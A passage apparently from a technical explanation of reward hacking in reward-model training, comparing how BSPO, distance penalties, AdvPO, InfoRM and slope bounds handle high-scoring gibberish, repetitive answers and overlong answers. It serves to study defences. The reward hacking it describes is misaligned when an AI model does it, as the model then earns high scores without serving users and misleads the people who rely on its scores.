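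BSPO and the distance penalties do not depend on disagreement, so they have a better chance. BSPO should reject the high-scoring gibberish described earlier, because at least one token is probably an implausible continuation of the last. It may not reject the repetitive answer, because language models often give further repetition a high probability once a text has begun to repeat itself. AdvPO, caution and InfoRM's distance penalty can lower the repetitive answer's score if its hidden numbers are unusual, but they cannot detect the problem if those numbers are much the same as a good answer's.

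Slope bounds have the same problem. In the length example, true preference is 3 at 1,000 tokens and its slopes in the data range from −0.1 to 0.4 points per hundred tokens, so the bounds at 2,000 tokens are 2 and 7. The true value there is −2, which is outside the bounds because preference falls faster beyond the data than within them. Clipping would leave the shared score of 7 unchanged. Maximising the lower bound would avoid the 2,000-token answer, but only because the data already include a decline.
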